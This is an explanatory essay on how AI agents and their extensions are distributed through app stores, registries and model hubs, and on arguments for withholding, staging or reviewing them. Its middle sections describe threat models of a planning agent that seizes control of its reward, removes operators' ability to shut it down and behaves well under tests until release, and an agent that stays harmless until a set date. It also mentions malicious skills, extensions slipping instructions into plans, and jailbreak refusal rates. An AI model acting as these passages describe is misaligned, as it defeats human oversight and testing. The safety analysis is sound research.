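# Governing the marketplaces that distribute autonomous AI agents

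## How agents reach the public

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps by acting in other systems. For example, an agent can look for the receipts for an expense claim, add them up and file the claim, whereas a chatbot can explain how to file it. Companies and hobbyists now distribute agents, and add-ons that extend what they can do, through app stores, directories inside chat assistants, public registries and sites that host AI models. Some operators of these channels check each item before anyone can install it, while others let almost anyone publish. Developers, security researchers and legislators disagree about whether the most autonomous agents belong in these channels and which rules the operators should have to follow.

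### Model, harness and extension

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" on the page for its own agent software. The model is the trained network, which takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file on its own. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Exame's *DeepSeek Harness chega a 1,54 milhão de usuários por dia* (2026), a Brazilian news report, describes this loop. The model interprets the request and may name an action. The harness carries out the action with whatever tools the user has switched on, records what happened and passes the result back. The model's next output either ends the task or names another action. Because an agent can access or change things only through its harness, much of the safety argument is about what the harness permits.

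An extension is an installable add-on that gives an agent new instructions or powers. Platforms call it a skill, a plugin, a connector or (in ChatGPT) an app. The guide to *ClawHub*, OpenClaw's skill registry, defines a skill as a folder with a file named SKILL.md and some supporting text files. *Inside the Skill Market* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists other optional contents, such as templates, examples and scripts, but only SKILL.md is mandatory.

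Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, offer a more exact definition. They write a skill as $S = (C, \pi, T, R)$. Take an expense sorter, an extension that reads a bank statement and puts each payment in a category:

- $C$ is the applicability condition, a yes-or-no test on what the agent observes and what goal it has. Is there a statement here, and does the user want it sorted?
- $\pi$ is the policy, which maps the observations and the history so far to the next action: read a line, choose "travel", write that in the spreadsheet.
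- $T$ is the termination condition. It holds once every line has a category.
- $R$ is the interface, meaning the skill's name, the inputs it takes and what it returns, so that the agent or another program can call it.

In this scheme, a tool is a single fixed operation, such as writing a file, and a skill combines tools. Two features of $\pi$ matter for policing a marketplace. It may be ordinary prose, which leaves an antivirus engine no program to examine. Its next step can also be to call another skill, so the expense sorter may trigger an extension from a different publisher.

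People install extensions made by others because the extensions seem to work. Jiang and colleagues cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered it by 1.3 points.

### Four kinds of channel

"Marketplace" covers any channel through which third parties distribute agents, extensions or models, whether or not money changes hands. Four kinds matter, and they differ mostly in who reviews an item before the public can get it.

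Apple's App Store and Google Play carry the phone apps of OpenAI, Anthropic and many smaller firms. The operator of each store must approve an app before it appears, and Apple publishes the rules it applies. But after Apple has approved the ChatGPT app and someone has installed it, the app can gain abilities from OpenAI's servers and from a directory that OpenAI runs.

ChatGPT's app directory belongs to a newer kind of channel, the catalogue inside an AI company's own product. Developers submit an app, OpenAI reviews it, and users find it in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) gives ordering groceries and turning an outline into a slide deck as examples of what an app might do. VentureBeat's *OpenAI now accepting ChatGPT app submissions from third party devs* put the audience at over 800 million users, who can use an installed app by typing @ and its name.

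Anthropic's arrangement for Claude Code, its coding agent, is looser and has several tiers. According to the notes of one developer, laoujin (2026), an official marketplace comes with the product and held about 101 plugins in May 2026, 33 from Anthropic and 68 from partners. Laoujin also describes a community marketplace that takes submissions after automated safety screening. Anyone can start a marketplace, because it is only a catalogue file at a reachable address, and Anthropic's *创建和分发 plugin marketplace* explains how to write one. *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (Kapner, 2026), published on Red Hat's developer site, describes a system with "no centralized vetting, no code signing, no runtime sandboxing". This seems to conflict with the screening that laoujin reports, and it probably describes the self-hosted catalogues best.

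ClawHub is an open registry, a marketplace where almost anyone can publish without prior approval. It serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. Everything on it is free and public. Counts of what such registries hold deserve some suspicion, though. Cao and colleagues ran 110 search terms through ClawHub and three other skill marketplaces, finishing in June 2026, and collected 775,790 results. After they removed duplicates, 25,139 skills remained. (Much of the shrinkage presumably comes from the same skill turning up under many search terms. The terms all concerned software engineering, so 25,139 is not the size of the market either.)

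Model hubs and cloud marketplaces distribute the models themselves. On Hugging Face, the best-known hub, a developer can publish open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and alter. People also upload whole programs to the site; one user has uploaded 351 files that include OpenClaw's documentation. On Amazon's Bedrock, a cloud marketplace, customers call models from several developers over the internet. The weights of the closed models stay on Amazon's servers, so Amazon can cut off a customer's access, which nobody can do to a person who has already downloaded open weights.

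### An expense sorter, from publication to removal

A publisher is the person or organisation that puts an item on a marketplace. If a bookkeeper writes the expense sorter and lists it there for strangers to use, she is its publisher.

To publish on ClawHub, she needs an account with GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. She runs a command that gives the skill's name, its version number and a list of changes. The OpenClaw documentation says the account must be at least a week old, a rule meant to slow abuse. GitHub could stop her by suspending the account, and ClawHub could refuse the upload, but no person has to read what she wrote. To publish on ChatGPT, she would submit the sorter and wait for a review. Alpic's *How to publish your MCP app on ChatGPT*, a guide from a company that takes apps through the process, warns that OpenAI allows one active review per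 plugin, so a mistake means waiting through another full review.

At the listing stage, ClawHub runs automated checks and shows the results on the skill's public page, with links to the findings of VirusTotal (a service that passes files through many antivirus engines), ClawScan and a static analysis, which examines code without running it. If a check holds a release, it may disappear from the public catalogue, though its publisher can still see it in their dashboard. ClawHub lists a skill unless a scanner or moderator finds a reason to block it, whereas OpenAI's reviewers must approve a submission before it appears.

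Ranking matters because a listed agent that nobody finds does neither harm nor good. Whoever controls the ranking can therefore push a doubtful agent out of sight without the trouble of removing it. ClawHub ranks by stars and downloads, among other uses of that data, according to a copy of its guide at OpenClaw Lab. HOL's *Best DeepSeek plugins*, an unofficial registry, ranks plugins for DeepSeek's agent by its own trust score. In November 2026 its top entry scored 93 out of 100 and ranked above a plugin with more than twice as many stars, even though it carried the security label "Needs review". HOL warns on the same page that a scan does not guarantee safety.

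Then a user installs the sorter, usually with one command or one click. The ClawHub documentation advises people to check the source links, version history and scan status first. Kapner believes that most developers run the install command without reading any of the code. He cites no survey, but this is easy to believe. Reading the code would often be feasible, though, because the software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues measured average 2,078 tokens, perhaps 1,500 words. An employer who manages the computer could forbid the installation.

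The sorter's access depends more on the harness than on the marketplace. When a user first connects an app, ChatGPT shows a prompt about the data its developer may receive, and OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* tells developers to collect only the minimum they need. According to Kapner, a Claude Code plug-in gets full access to the user's terminal, local files and environment variables, the last of which often hold passwords and access keys. A sorter installed this way would get all of that access even if it needed only one bank statement. To limit the access, the harness's maker could build narrower permissions, the user could decline, and the bank could issue a key that reads transactions but cannot move money.

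While the sorter runs, each action passes through the harness, which can pause to ask for permission or let the action proceed without asking. Starry Hope's *DeepSeek Harness Coding Agent on Omarchy* (2026) describes a Linux system that starts DeepSeek's agent in "Full access" mode, where it runs commands without asking first. Engineers use the term runtime containment for limits on what an agent or extension can reach while it runs, whatever its review found. The company that serves the model could also intervene at this stage, since every turn of the loop sends it a request. The company may also know which extensions are active. Lasn's *DeepSeek Harness Keeps Uploading Your Sessions After You Turn Telemetry Off* quotes code that by default sends DeepSeek the name and version of every active plugin, including private ones. Lasn reasonably objects to this on privacy grounds, but the same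 list would let DeepSeek spot a plugin it knew to be harmful.

Some weeks later the bookkeeper adds support for foreign currencies and publishes a new version. OpenClaw records where each skill came from so that an update fetches the same package, and Claude Code's marketplaces support automatic updates. But the user approved the old version, and the new one may come from someone who has bought or stolen the bookkeeper's account. ClawHub applies its upload gates and automated checks to OpenClaw releases as well as to first listings, which gives the operator another chance to catch a problem. A cautious user can also wait before updating.

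Suppose the new version secretly copies bank statements to a stranger's server. Any signed-in ClawHub user can report it, with a reason. An OpenClaw guide states that more than three separate reports hide a skill by default, after which moderators can restore it, delete it or ban its publisher. Four rivals with accounts could therefore temporarily hide a harmless expense sorter, which presumably explains why each user may have only 20 active reports and why abusing the reporting button can lead to a ban. Hiding a skill prevents new installations but leaves existing copies on users' machines. Removing or disabling those copies is a recall, which must be done by the users or by someone who controls the harness. A listing can also remain after its source code is gone. Of 13,564 software-engineering skills that Cao and colleagues had identified, 2,067 linked to source repositories that no longer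 existed.

### From AutoGPT to DeepSeek Harness

In spring 2023 the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT, a program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 model in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in. It had no store. People copied it from GitHub, set it up by hand and paid for the model's use themselves. In January 2024 OpenAI opened its GPT Store for customised versions of ChatGPT, which their makers built from instructions, uploaded files and optional links to outside services. OpenAI then opened ChatGPT to third-party app submissions in December 2025. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT to third party apps after review process* calls this a shift from limited sharing of GPTs to a structured marketplace.

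OpenClaw drew wide attention in early 2026. ClawHub came with it, as did an attack that put nearly 1,200 malicious skills on a major marketplace, by Jiang and colleagues' count. Cao and colleagues date the rapid growth of skills to the same winter. They counted skills by the month in which publishers last updated them, and the number rose sharply after December 2025, to 2,042 in January, and mostly kept rising until May. Actual growth was probably less steep, because revising an old skill moves it to a newer month.

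DeepSeek Harness shows how fast such a system can now grow. DeepSeek released it with its source code on 13 August 2026. Two days later, more than 700 public GitHub repositories carried its plugin tag, according to *DeepSeek Harness插件一夜燃爆GitHub* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. The Business Times' *DeepSeek’s AI agent platform hits 1.54 million daily users* reports that daily users rose nearly sixfold, from about 271,000 at the end of September, just after the desktop version came out, to 1.54 million on 4 November. By then DeepSeek counted some 35,000 plugins, which varied widely in sophistication.

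All of these user figures come from DeepSeek, and no independent auditor has checked them. They also cover only people who use DeepSeek's official API, the service through which programs call its models, so they leave out anyone who runs the harness with another firm's model. The Business Times reports that 60 per cent of users build at least one plugin, whereas TechNode's *DeepSeek plans official plugin marketplace as Harness daily users reach 1.54 million* (2026) reports that they create or install one, which is more plausible. At the end of September, DeepSeek had reported that roughly the same share of users used third-party plugins. If that share held steady, the number of daily users with such plugins grew from about 160,000 to over 900,000 while the system still had no official marketplace.

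They got their plugins by other routes. DeepSeek's site links to the GitHub page for the plugin tag, where a repository appears once its owner adds the tag. 智东西's *DeepSeek Harness装上桌面*, a Chinese report on the desktop release, explains that desktop users can also install a package directly from npm, a public registry of JavaScript code, by typing its name. The desktop page for installing plugins also shows where a plugin came from and lets the user disable or uninstall it. By late October there was also an experimental "Discover" tab where users could add plugin indexes that third parties maintain, according to the same outlet's *DeepSeek Harness不可错过的12款神器！还有崔添翼推荐的* (2026).

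DeepSeek's design also lets plugins replace more of the system than is usual. Every capability is a replaceable plugin, including the sandbox, which confines what running code can reach. A third-party plugin could therefore replace the component that is supposed to restrain the others. Some plugins never pass through a marketplace, so rules about listings would not cover them. In "Creator mode", a user describes what they want and the agent writes the plugin itself. In a demonstration on DeepSeek's product page, it builds, installs and tests a small timer in under five and a half minutes.

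The official marketplace had not opened by 9 November 2026. Exame reported that day that it had no launch date. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents with a summary checked the same day, lists the marketplace only as planned, with participation details pending. TechNode reported that DeepSeek has promised better plugin security, but the company has announced no checks that a plugin must pass before listing. It has not said publicly whether the marketplace will be more like Apple's store or ClawHub.

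Others have firmer views on that choice. Some would keep the most autonomous agents out of general distribution, or release them to gradually more users, until there is good evidence that they are safe to distribute. Advocates of reviewed stores would allow distribution if an operator checks each agent and extension before listing it. Defenders of open publication would let anyone publish and rely on scanning, user reports and containment on the user's own machine to limit the damage. Still others would legally require marketplace operators to vet, trace and recall what they distribute, and hold them responsible for the harm if they fail to do so.

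## The case for withholding or staging release

The researchers with the strongest arguments for withholding autonomous agents argued that nobody should build certain agents at all, and mostly did not write about marketplaces. Anyone who accepts their view will also want to keep those agents out of app stores. A weaker view is that a company may study such an agent in its laboratory but should not yet offer it to the public.

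### Ceding control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues (2025) argue that the risk to people grows as users cede more control to an agent. All four worked at the model hub Hugging Face. They rate systems from zero to four stars by how much of a program's flow the model decides. The last column below applies their levels to the expense sorter.

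| Stars | Term | What the model decides | The expense sorter at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | The model writes a summary of the month's spending, and the program prints it |
| 1 | Router | Which of several fixed paths to take | The model labels a statement "business" or "personal", and the program does the rest |
| 2 | Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | The model files one payment under "travel" |
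| 3 | Multi-step agent | Which step comes next, and when to stop | The model works through the whole statement |
| 4 | Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | The model meets an unfamiliar file format, writes a program to read it and runs the program |

The developer decides which functions an agent with up to three stars can use. The developer of a three-star sorter can stop it from contacting a stranger's server by giving it no function that does so, but a four-star sorter could write that function itself. Mitchell and colleagues treat the last step, from three stars to four, as different in kind for security because a four-star agent can cause breaches that its developers did not foresee.

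Their evidence is a set of claims about the benefits and risks of agents, which they collected from product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports. They did not measure accident rates. They sorted the claims under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and efficiency, and judge that risk rises with autonomy for nine of them. The effect on the other five is mixed. For example, a more autonomous agent is more efficient because it gets more done, but it can also make more mistakes that someone has to find and undo. They worry most about safety, because steps that look harmless one at a time can combine into something harmful, and an agent that operates a screen as a person would can delete files or spend money without setting off any alarm. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people discovered the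 error by checking one warning system against another.

It is hard to dispute that risk grows with autonomy, since an agent that can do more without asking has more chances to do something wrong. But a marketplace operator would also need to know how much the risk grows, which the survey cannot show. Mitchell and colleagues also claim that full autonomy has no clear benefit, which looks weak given that a coding agent can write a program, run it, read the error and fix it. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which a person keeps some control, and much of the disagreement is over whether that coding agent counts as semi-autonomous.

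### Agents that no test can clear

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a paper in *Science* by computer scientists and legal scholars, makes a narrower argument about the graver danger of long-term planning agents. Such an agent compares plans and favours the one it predicts will best serve a goal over a long period. An agent that ran a company to maximise its profit over ten years would qualify.

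Michael Cohen, the lead author, explained the danger on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in 2024. His main example is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to choose whatever actions earn it the most reward. Suppose it forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do. One hypothesis will be that reward comes from a physical process, such as its operators entering a number into a computer, and that it could enter the number itself. If this is easy to test, a system that seeks useful information will test it. Controlling the number then earns more reward than doing the work. The operators could still take back the computer or switch the system off, so getting the most reward over time means removing their ability to do either.

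Cohen's argument applies only to a particular class of designs, and only if the agent is able to take control. He expects that some possible long-term planning agents would be magnificent, but says nobody knows how to build those reliably or tell them from the others.

Testing whether an agent would escape human control creates a problem. If the test gives the agent a real chance to escape, the agent may take it. If the chance is fake, an agent that notices has a strong reason to behave well until its release. Tests with a fake chance could therefore work for years on agents that do not recognise them, but Cohen thinks we could learn nothing from those results about the first agent that does. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) describes a simpler way for testing to fail, in which an agent acts harmlessly until a set date, by which time it is already in use.

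This matters for marketplaces because a store's review is also a test. A reviewer may run an agent for an hour, or perhaps a week, in conditions that a capable agent could learn to recognise. If Cohen is right, the most capable planners would not be safe to list, however careful the reviewer was.

Cohen and colleagues would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory. They suggest that regulators approximate "sufficiently capable" with a list of dangerous capabilities and an estimate of the computing power that could produce them. They would exempt systems that purely imitate people, and would relax the rules once researchers can verify that a planner is safe. They admit that the ban would also stop some harmless systems.

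The argument gives little reason to remove today's ordinary agents from marketplaces. In 2024 Cohen classed chatbots as weak reinforcement learners that owed most of their strength to imitating human text, and an expense sorter built on one presumably falls far below any threshold he would set. But the argument does give a reason to settle the rule early because, if it is right, dangerous agents could arrive and still pass every test.

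### Fifteen errors a day

The case for withholding does not have to rest on agents that scheme. Ordinary mistakes become frequent when enough people use the same software. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an agent makes one serious error in every 100,000 user-days, where a user-day is one person using it for one day and a serious error is something like emptying the wrong account. Across DeepSeek Harness's 1.54 million daily users, that makes

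$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 1{,}540{,}000 \approx 15 \text{ serious errors a day,}$$

or about 5,600 a year. The error rate is invented, and nobody has published a real one for DeepSeek Harness. But 100,000 days is about 274 years, so almost every individual user would find this agent perfectly reliable. Their good experience would say little about whether it was safe to distribute so widely.

This calculation leaves out the benefits, which also grow with the number of users, and the mistakes that people would make if they did these tasks themselves. But it also spreads errors evenly over time, whereas a faulty update to a popular extension could hit thousands of people on the same afternoon. Whatever the true error rate is, a distributor can quickly change the number of users. If only 1,000 people had the agent, the same error rate would produce one serious error about every 100 days.

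### Vetted users first

Staged release applies this reasoning without a ban. A company releases a model or agent to people it has vetted, watches what happens, and then gives access to more people.

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in this way. Any agent built on Astra gains its abilities, so restrictions on the model carry over to the agents that marketplaces distribute. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its internal safety policy. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached that level. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person directing each step.

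OpenAI then gave different users different levels of access to Astra. Fortune (2026) reported that a small group of "alpha testers", including organisations that protect critical infrastructure, would have its full cyber capabilities. A later Fortune report (2026) said that approved customers of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, could use a version that permits common defensive tasks. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the wider release began with Daybreak organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers to follow "in the coming days".

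The general version of Astra has safeguards that can interrupt an agent in the middle of a task. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, may ask the user to review a flagged action, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops. The safeguards can also flag legitimate work unrelated to security. The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of prohibited requests when testers tried to get round its safeguards, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in 12 still got through, which helps to explain why OpenAI also restricted who could use the strongest cyber functions.

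In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with looser safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) links the release to the high refusal rates many defenders had met when using AI companies' leading models. Anthropic was stricter with its Mythos model, which it had limited to around 50 organisations by April 2026, according to Dataconomy (2026).

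In cybersecurity, staging a release has the added benefit that defenders who get a model first can find and repair software flaws before attackers have the same help. This benefit applies less clearly to an agent that manages expenses, because early users would mostly find the agent's own faults.

The length of each stage also matters. Astra was due to pass from Daybreak organisations to paying customers within days, which is long enough to notice a disastrous bug but far too short to detect the rare error in the calculation above. Customers still complained, and TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the staggered rollout and promised broader access soon. Any company that sells access will face this pressure every time, so ending a stage only when a fixed set of evidence has been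 collected would be more credible than promising to end it soon. OpenAI's separate limits on the strongest cyber functions seem more substantial, since they stayed in place when ordinary customers got the model.

Staging also depends on continued control over access, so it does not work for open weights.

### Is the line already behind us?

Ordinary coding agents write and run new code, which makes them fully autonomous by the wording of Mitchell and colleagues' table. Osogami listed generating and executing code among agents' existing abilities in March 2025, and DeepSeek's Creator mode now relies on those abilities. A marketplace that excluded every agent the table classes as fully autonomous would have to remove some of its most useful software, while people who already had that software kept using it.

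Mitchell and colleagues have a partial answer, because their opening definition is narrower than their table. It describes a fully autonomous system as one that writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent confined to one folder, with no internet connection, would therefore be permitted however much code it wrote. The same agent could become fully autonomous when its user gives it full access to the computer. On this reading, a marketplace should control the limits that come with an agent. It could refuse agents that start with full access, and extensions that remove the limits. The second rule would be difficult for DeepSeek, which has made the sandbox itself a replaceable plugin.

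Osogami, who works at IBM, would instead measure autonomy by how many actions an agent takes in a row before a person steps in. He rejects thresholds based on training compute because much of a modern agent's ability comes from computation it performs while running. The simplest form of his rule allows an agent to take $T$ actions unsupervised if experience shows that runs of up to $T-1$ actions carry very low risk, since runs of up to $T$ actions should then carry low risk. Presumably the limit can rise again after enough of these longer runs go well. This is also a form of staged release, in which the length of the unsupervised run grows instead of the number of users.

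A harness could easily limit the number of steps an agent takes, since every action already passes through it. But Osogami assumes that each action is harmless, because developers can identify the harmful ones and exclude them. This is reasonable for the expense sorter, which has only a few possible actions. But a coding agent can erase a disk with one command, or put a thousand operations in a script and run it as a single step. Counting steps would do little to restrain it unless the harness also limited what each step could affect.

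So the objection rules out a ban on agents that write code, but it does not justify releasing them to the public with no limits on what that code can do.

### What only the public can find

A laboratory's few testers behave alike, so they miss faults that appear when the public uses an agent on old computers, with strange files and odd requests. Withholding the agent may therefore protect the public but leave those faults undiscovered.

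This objection is strong when errors are rare. At the same invented rate of one serious error in 100,000 user-days, the chance of seeing none in $n$ user-days is roughly $e^{-n/100{,}000}$, which falls to 5 per cent when $n$ reaches about 300,000. It would take 1,000 testers 300 days to accumulate that many user-days, while DeepSeek's 1.54 million users would do so in under five hours.

Cohen answers that openly releasing a model that poses a serious risk so people can study it is a bit like releasing a pathogen into the wild for study, and that some things are better examined in a lab. This is persuasive if one failure could be catastrophic, because nobody could then use what was learned. It is much less persuasive for an agent whose worst likely error is a wrong payment that the bank can reverse.

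AI models may also cause harm outside the laboratory before they are released. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that two models OpenAI was still testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) treats the incident as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. A ban on marketplace listings would not have prevented the breach. Cohen and colleagues can reply that this is why they would regulate building dangerous agents as well as selling them.

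For the less catastrophic errors, staging provides most of the information with a small part of the harm. If 1,000 people use the agent for 30 days and 10,000 use it for the next 30, they supply 330,000 user-days and, at the invented rate, suffer about three serious errors. A release to all 1.54 million users over the same 60 days would produce about 920. The comparison assumes that early users resemble later ones and that somebody notices the errors, and neither is certain. The security team at an electricity company will probably watch an agent more closely than a bookkeeper who clicks "allow" to dismiss the prompts, so a good second stage would include some users like the bookkeeper.

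Staged release does much less against the agent Cohen fears. If the agent can detect that only vetted users have it, or is waiting until a later date to act, then a first stage without incidents is no evidence of safety.

### Are language agents the safer kind?

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in a 2023 essay that agents built on language models reduce the danger of losing control of advanced AI. They were mainly comparing these agents with traditional reinforcement learners, which pursue whatever their reward function measures. If they are right, holding back language-model agents might steer developers towards something worse.

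Some researchers claim that language agents ease three problems. The first is the difficulty of stating a goal. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated robot for the height of a red block's underside, hoping it would stack the block on a blue one, but it learned to flip the red block over. A person can tell a language agent in English to stack the blocks. The second is that a trained system may learn a goal that resembles the intended one only during training. In another experiment, agents that learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys when few chests were left. A language agent can use its general knowledge to work out that spare keys are useless. The third is that neural networks are hard to understand. A language agent keeps its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences in a file, where people can read them.

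Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then attach numbers. They start from an estimate by the researcher Joseph Carlsmith, who breaks the route to catastrophe into steps. Given that someone builds artificial general intelligence, he puts the probability at 0.4 that safe systems prove much harder to build than dangerous ones, at 0.65 that some systems then seek power, at 0.4 that this permanently disempowers humanity, and at 0.95 that the result counts as an existential catastrophe. Multiplied together:

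$$0.4 \times 0.65 \times 0.4 \times 0.95 \approx 0.10$$

On the philosophers' more optimistic reading, language agents cut the first and third figures to a tenth of their value and halve the second, which lowers the risk 200-fold, to about 0.0005. On their more modest reading, language agents halve the first and third figures and cut the second by a quarter, which lowers the risk about fivefold, to about 0.019. No experiment decides between the two readings, and the reductions are the philosophers' own judgements, so the numbers mainly show how much the estimate depends on what "substantially" means.

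Their argument also relies on an outdated picture of language agents. They suppose that the underlying model has no information about the agent's design, or even that its outputs drive an agent, and so would have no reason to mislead anyone. But a modern harness gives the model a list of tools and the result of each action. Developers have also used far more reinforcement learning to train models since 2023, which weakens the contrast between language agents and the systems that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini feared. Cohen, who likewise trusts imitation of humans more than reinforcement learning, would presumably consider this a change for the worse.

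Even if they are right about which design is safer, that does not mean a marketplace should distribute it widely. Their estimate covers loss of control but excludes the deliberate use of AI to cause a catastrophe. They also concede that building no agents may be safer, and they recommend language agents only on the assumption that someone will invest in agents of some kind. Staged release is compatible with that advice.

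The readable plan is the part of their case that matters most for distribution. They suggest that a second, weaker model could grade each plan for danger and block the agent when a plan fails. This could work on a marketplace agent, provided the harness runs the check and no extension can switch it off. But an extension can add its own instructions to the text the agent plans from. The person or program reading the plan would then have to work out whether a step, such as sending a bank statement to a new address, came from the user or from a stranger's extension.

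## The case for reviewed stores

The operator of a reviewed store inspects an unknown developer's extension and tries to identify the developer before anyone installs it.

Much of the argument for reviewed stores is that one reviewer can do the checking for everyone. Suppose 100,000 people install the expense sorter. If each of them spent five minutes reading its instructions, that would take more than 8,000 hours in total, and most would not know what to look for. A trained reviewer could spend a full working day on the sorter, about a thousandth of that time, and the result would also protect the people who would never have read the instructions.

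Checking publishers' legal identities also lets an operator punish those who steal. It can close their accounts, recognise them if they apply again and give their names to the police. This threat works best on publishers with paying customers and years of good reviews, and poorly on those who have just registered with somebody else's documents.

### An expense sorter under Apple's rules

Apple's *App Review Guidelines* say that experts review every app and that Apple scans each one for malware. Developers must give the reviewers full access, including a demonstration account or mode if the app has accounts. The table applies the 6 February 2026 edition to an iPhone app that the bookkeeper might make from her expense sorter.

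| Subject | Apple's rule | What it means for the expense sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher identity | Developers must provide truthful, verifiable and current details. In highly regulated fields such as banking, the legal entity that provides the service should submit the app | The bookkeeper may have to form a company before she can publish |
| Data access | An app should request only data relevant to its core purpose. It must get explicit permission before sharing personal data with third parties, including third-party AI | The app must ask before it sends a bank statement to another company's model |
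| Confirmation | An app may message people from the user's contacts only when the user chooses to contact each one, and must first describe how the message will appear | The app cannot chase every late-paying client with one tap |
| Updates | Developers must describe every new feature specifically to the reviewers | "Adds foreign currencies" would do, but "various improvements" would not |
| Removal | Apple can remove an app and close its developer's account. The developer can appeal against a review, or propose improvements to get the account back | A thief loses the listing, and an honest bookkeeper can contest a mistake |

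Apple's identity rules require apps for "money management" to come from the financial institution that performs the service. A reviewer who read that phrase broadly would reject a lone bookkeeper's app, however good her code was. But the same rule makes it harder for a criminal to publish a fake banking app.

Apple's rules on confirmation have more gaps. They cover messages to contacts, recordings of the user and purchases through Apple Pay, but they do not generally require an app to ask before it deletes a file or books a flight. In an ordinary app, the user has just pressed a button to do these things, so asking again would usually be a nuisance. But an agent may take twenty such actions after one request, so a store operator that wanted to admit agents would have to specify which actions need the user's confirmation.

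OpenAI also reviews apps before listing them, but it has an advantage over Apple. It runs the harness as well as the store, so it could pause any single action.

Apple gives apps in its Mac App Store far less freedom than Anthropic gives Claude Code plug-ins. The apps must run in a sandbox, may not request full control of the computer, may not download extra code to add functions and may update only through the store. But people can also install Mac software from outside the store, as they do with Claude Code, so these rules don't apply to many of the most powerful agents.

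### Approving software that will change

Review before listing depends on people installing the program that the reviewer saw. Apple protects this condition with Guideline 2.5.2, which requires an app to be self-contained. The app may not read or write data outside its own area, or download, install or run code that adds or changes features in itself or another app. Google Play has long had a narrower rule. It bars apps from downloading executable code from outside the store but exempts code that has only indirect access to Android's functions, such as JavaScript in a web view.

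An agent can break the assumption even when its developer means no harm. When the expense sorter writes a program to read an unfamiliar file, it adds a feature that did not exist when the store approved the app. The bookkeeper might switch to a newer model on a remote server, which would change how the app behaves without changing any code on the phone.

Even if nothing changed, a reviewer could not try everything an agent might do. Suppose an agent has 20 tools and a task takes five actions. The number of possible sequences is

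$$20^5 = 3{,}200{,}000,$$

and a reviewer who tested one every minute, day and night, would need about six years. If the user adds an extension with five more tools, the number rises to $25^5$, or about 9.8 million. Most of these sequences are pointless, and a sensible reviewer would test only the suspicious ones. But two extensions can each pass review and still be dangerous together, for example if one reads bank statements and the other sends email.

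Reviewers are also short of time. Mendes (2026), in *Apple tightens App Store rules against apps that ‘do not add value’*, reports that Tim Cook told Apple's developer conference in June that the App Store was receiving well over 1,000 submissions an hour. Reviewing 1,000 submissions an hour for ten minutes each would take about 700 people working 40-hour weeks. Spending an hour on each, which is not long for reviewing an agent, would take 4,200. Automated checks presumably do much of this work already.

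In *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, Mendes (2026) reports that new App Store releases doubled in the first half of 2026 while downloads rose by 2 per cent, and links the surge in releases to AI tools that make apps easier to build. Apple therefore has many more apps to check but hardly any more downloads to protect, which weakens the argument from shared effort.

Apple's Guideline 4.7 partly addresses the problem of changing software. It covers software that an app offers but does not contain, such as chatbots, plug-ins and small programs written in web languages. The app's developer is responsible for all of this software, and must provide an index that links to it. The developer must also get the user's explicit consent each time before sharing data with any individual item. Apple's November 2025 revision clarified that such software may not use the phone's native functions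 without Apple's permission (Sifaoui, 2025, *Apple updates App Store rules on data use, age-gating, external software*).

This hands the review of many small items to the company that hosts them. On a plain reading, OpenAI would be responsible to Apple for every app that people can use inside ChatGPT on an iPhone. But the arrangement works poorly when an agent writes the program itself. The company can't index a program before it exists, and a program written for one user's unusual bank statement may be deleted a minute later. Apple also forbids apps from showing third-party plug-ins in an interface similar to the App Store, so a company that built a very good index might break that rule.

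An operator could instead approve the limits within which an agent works. The reviewer would ask what the expense sorter's worst possible program could reach. If it could reach only one folder and a bank key that cannot move money, what the agent writes matters much less. The approval would also stay useful longer, since the limits can remain fixed while the agent's behaviour changes. But the most useful agents often need wide access. If an agent asks to read every file and use the internet, the reviewer can do little except accept or refuse.

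### What Apple has announced about agents

By early November 2026, any developer could start connecting an app to Apple's own assistant, according to Apple's *Siri AI is now open to all developers*. The Information, a technology news outlet, had reported that Apple was planning a scheme to admit other companies' autonomous agents to the App Store, but Apple itself had not announced one.

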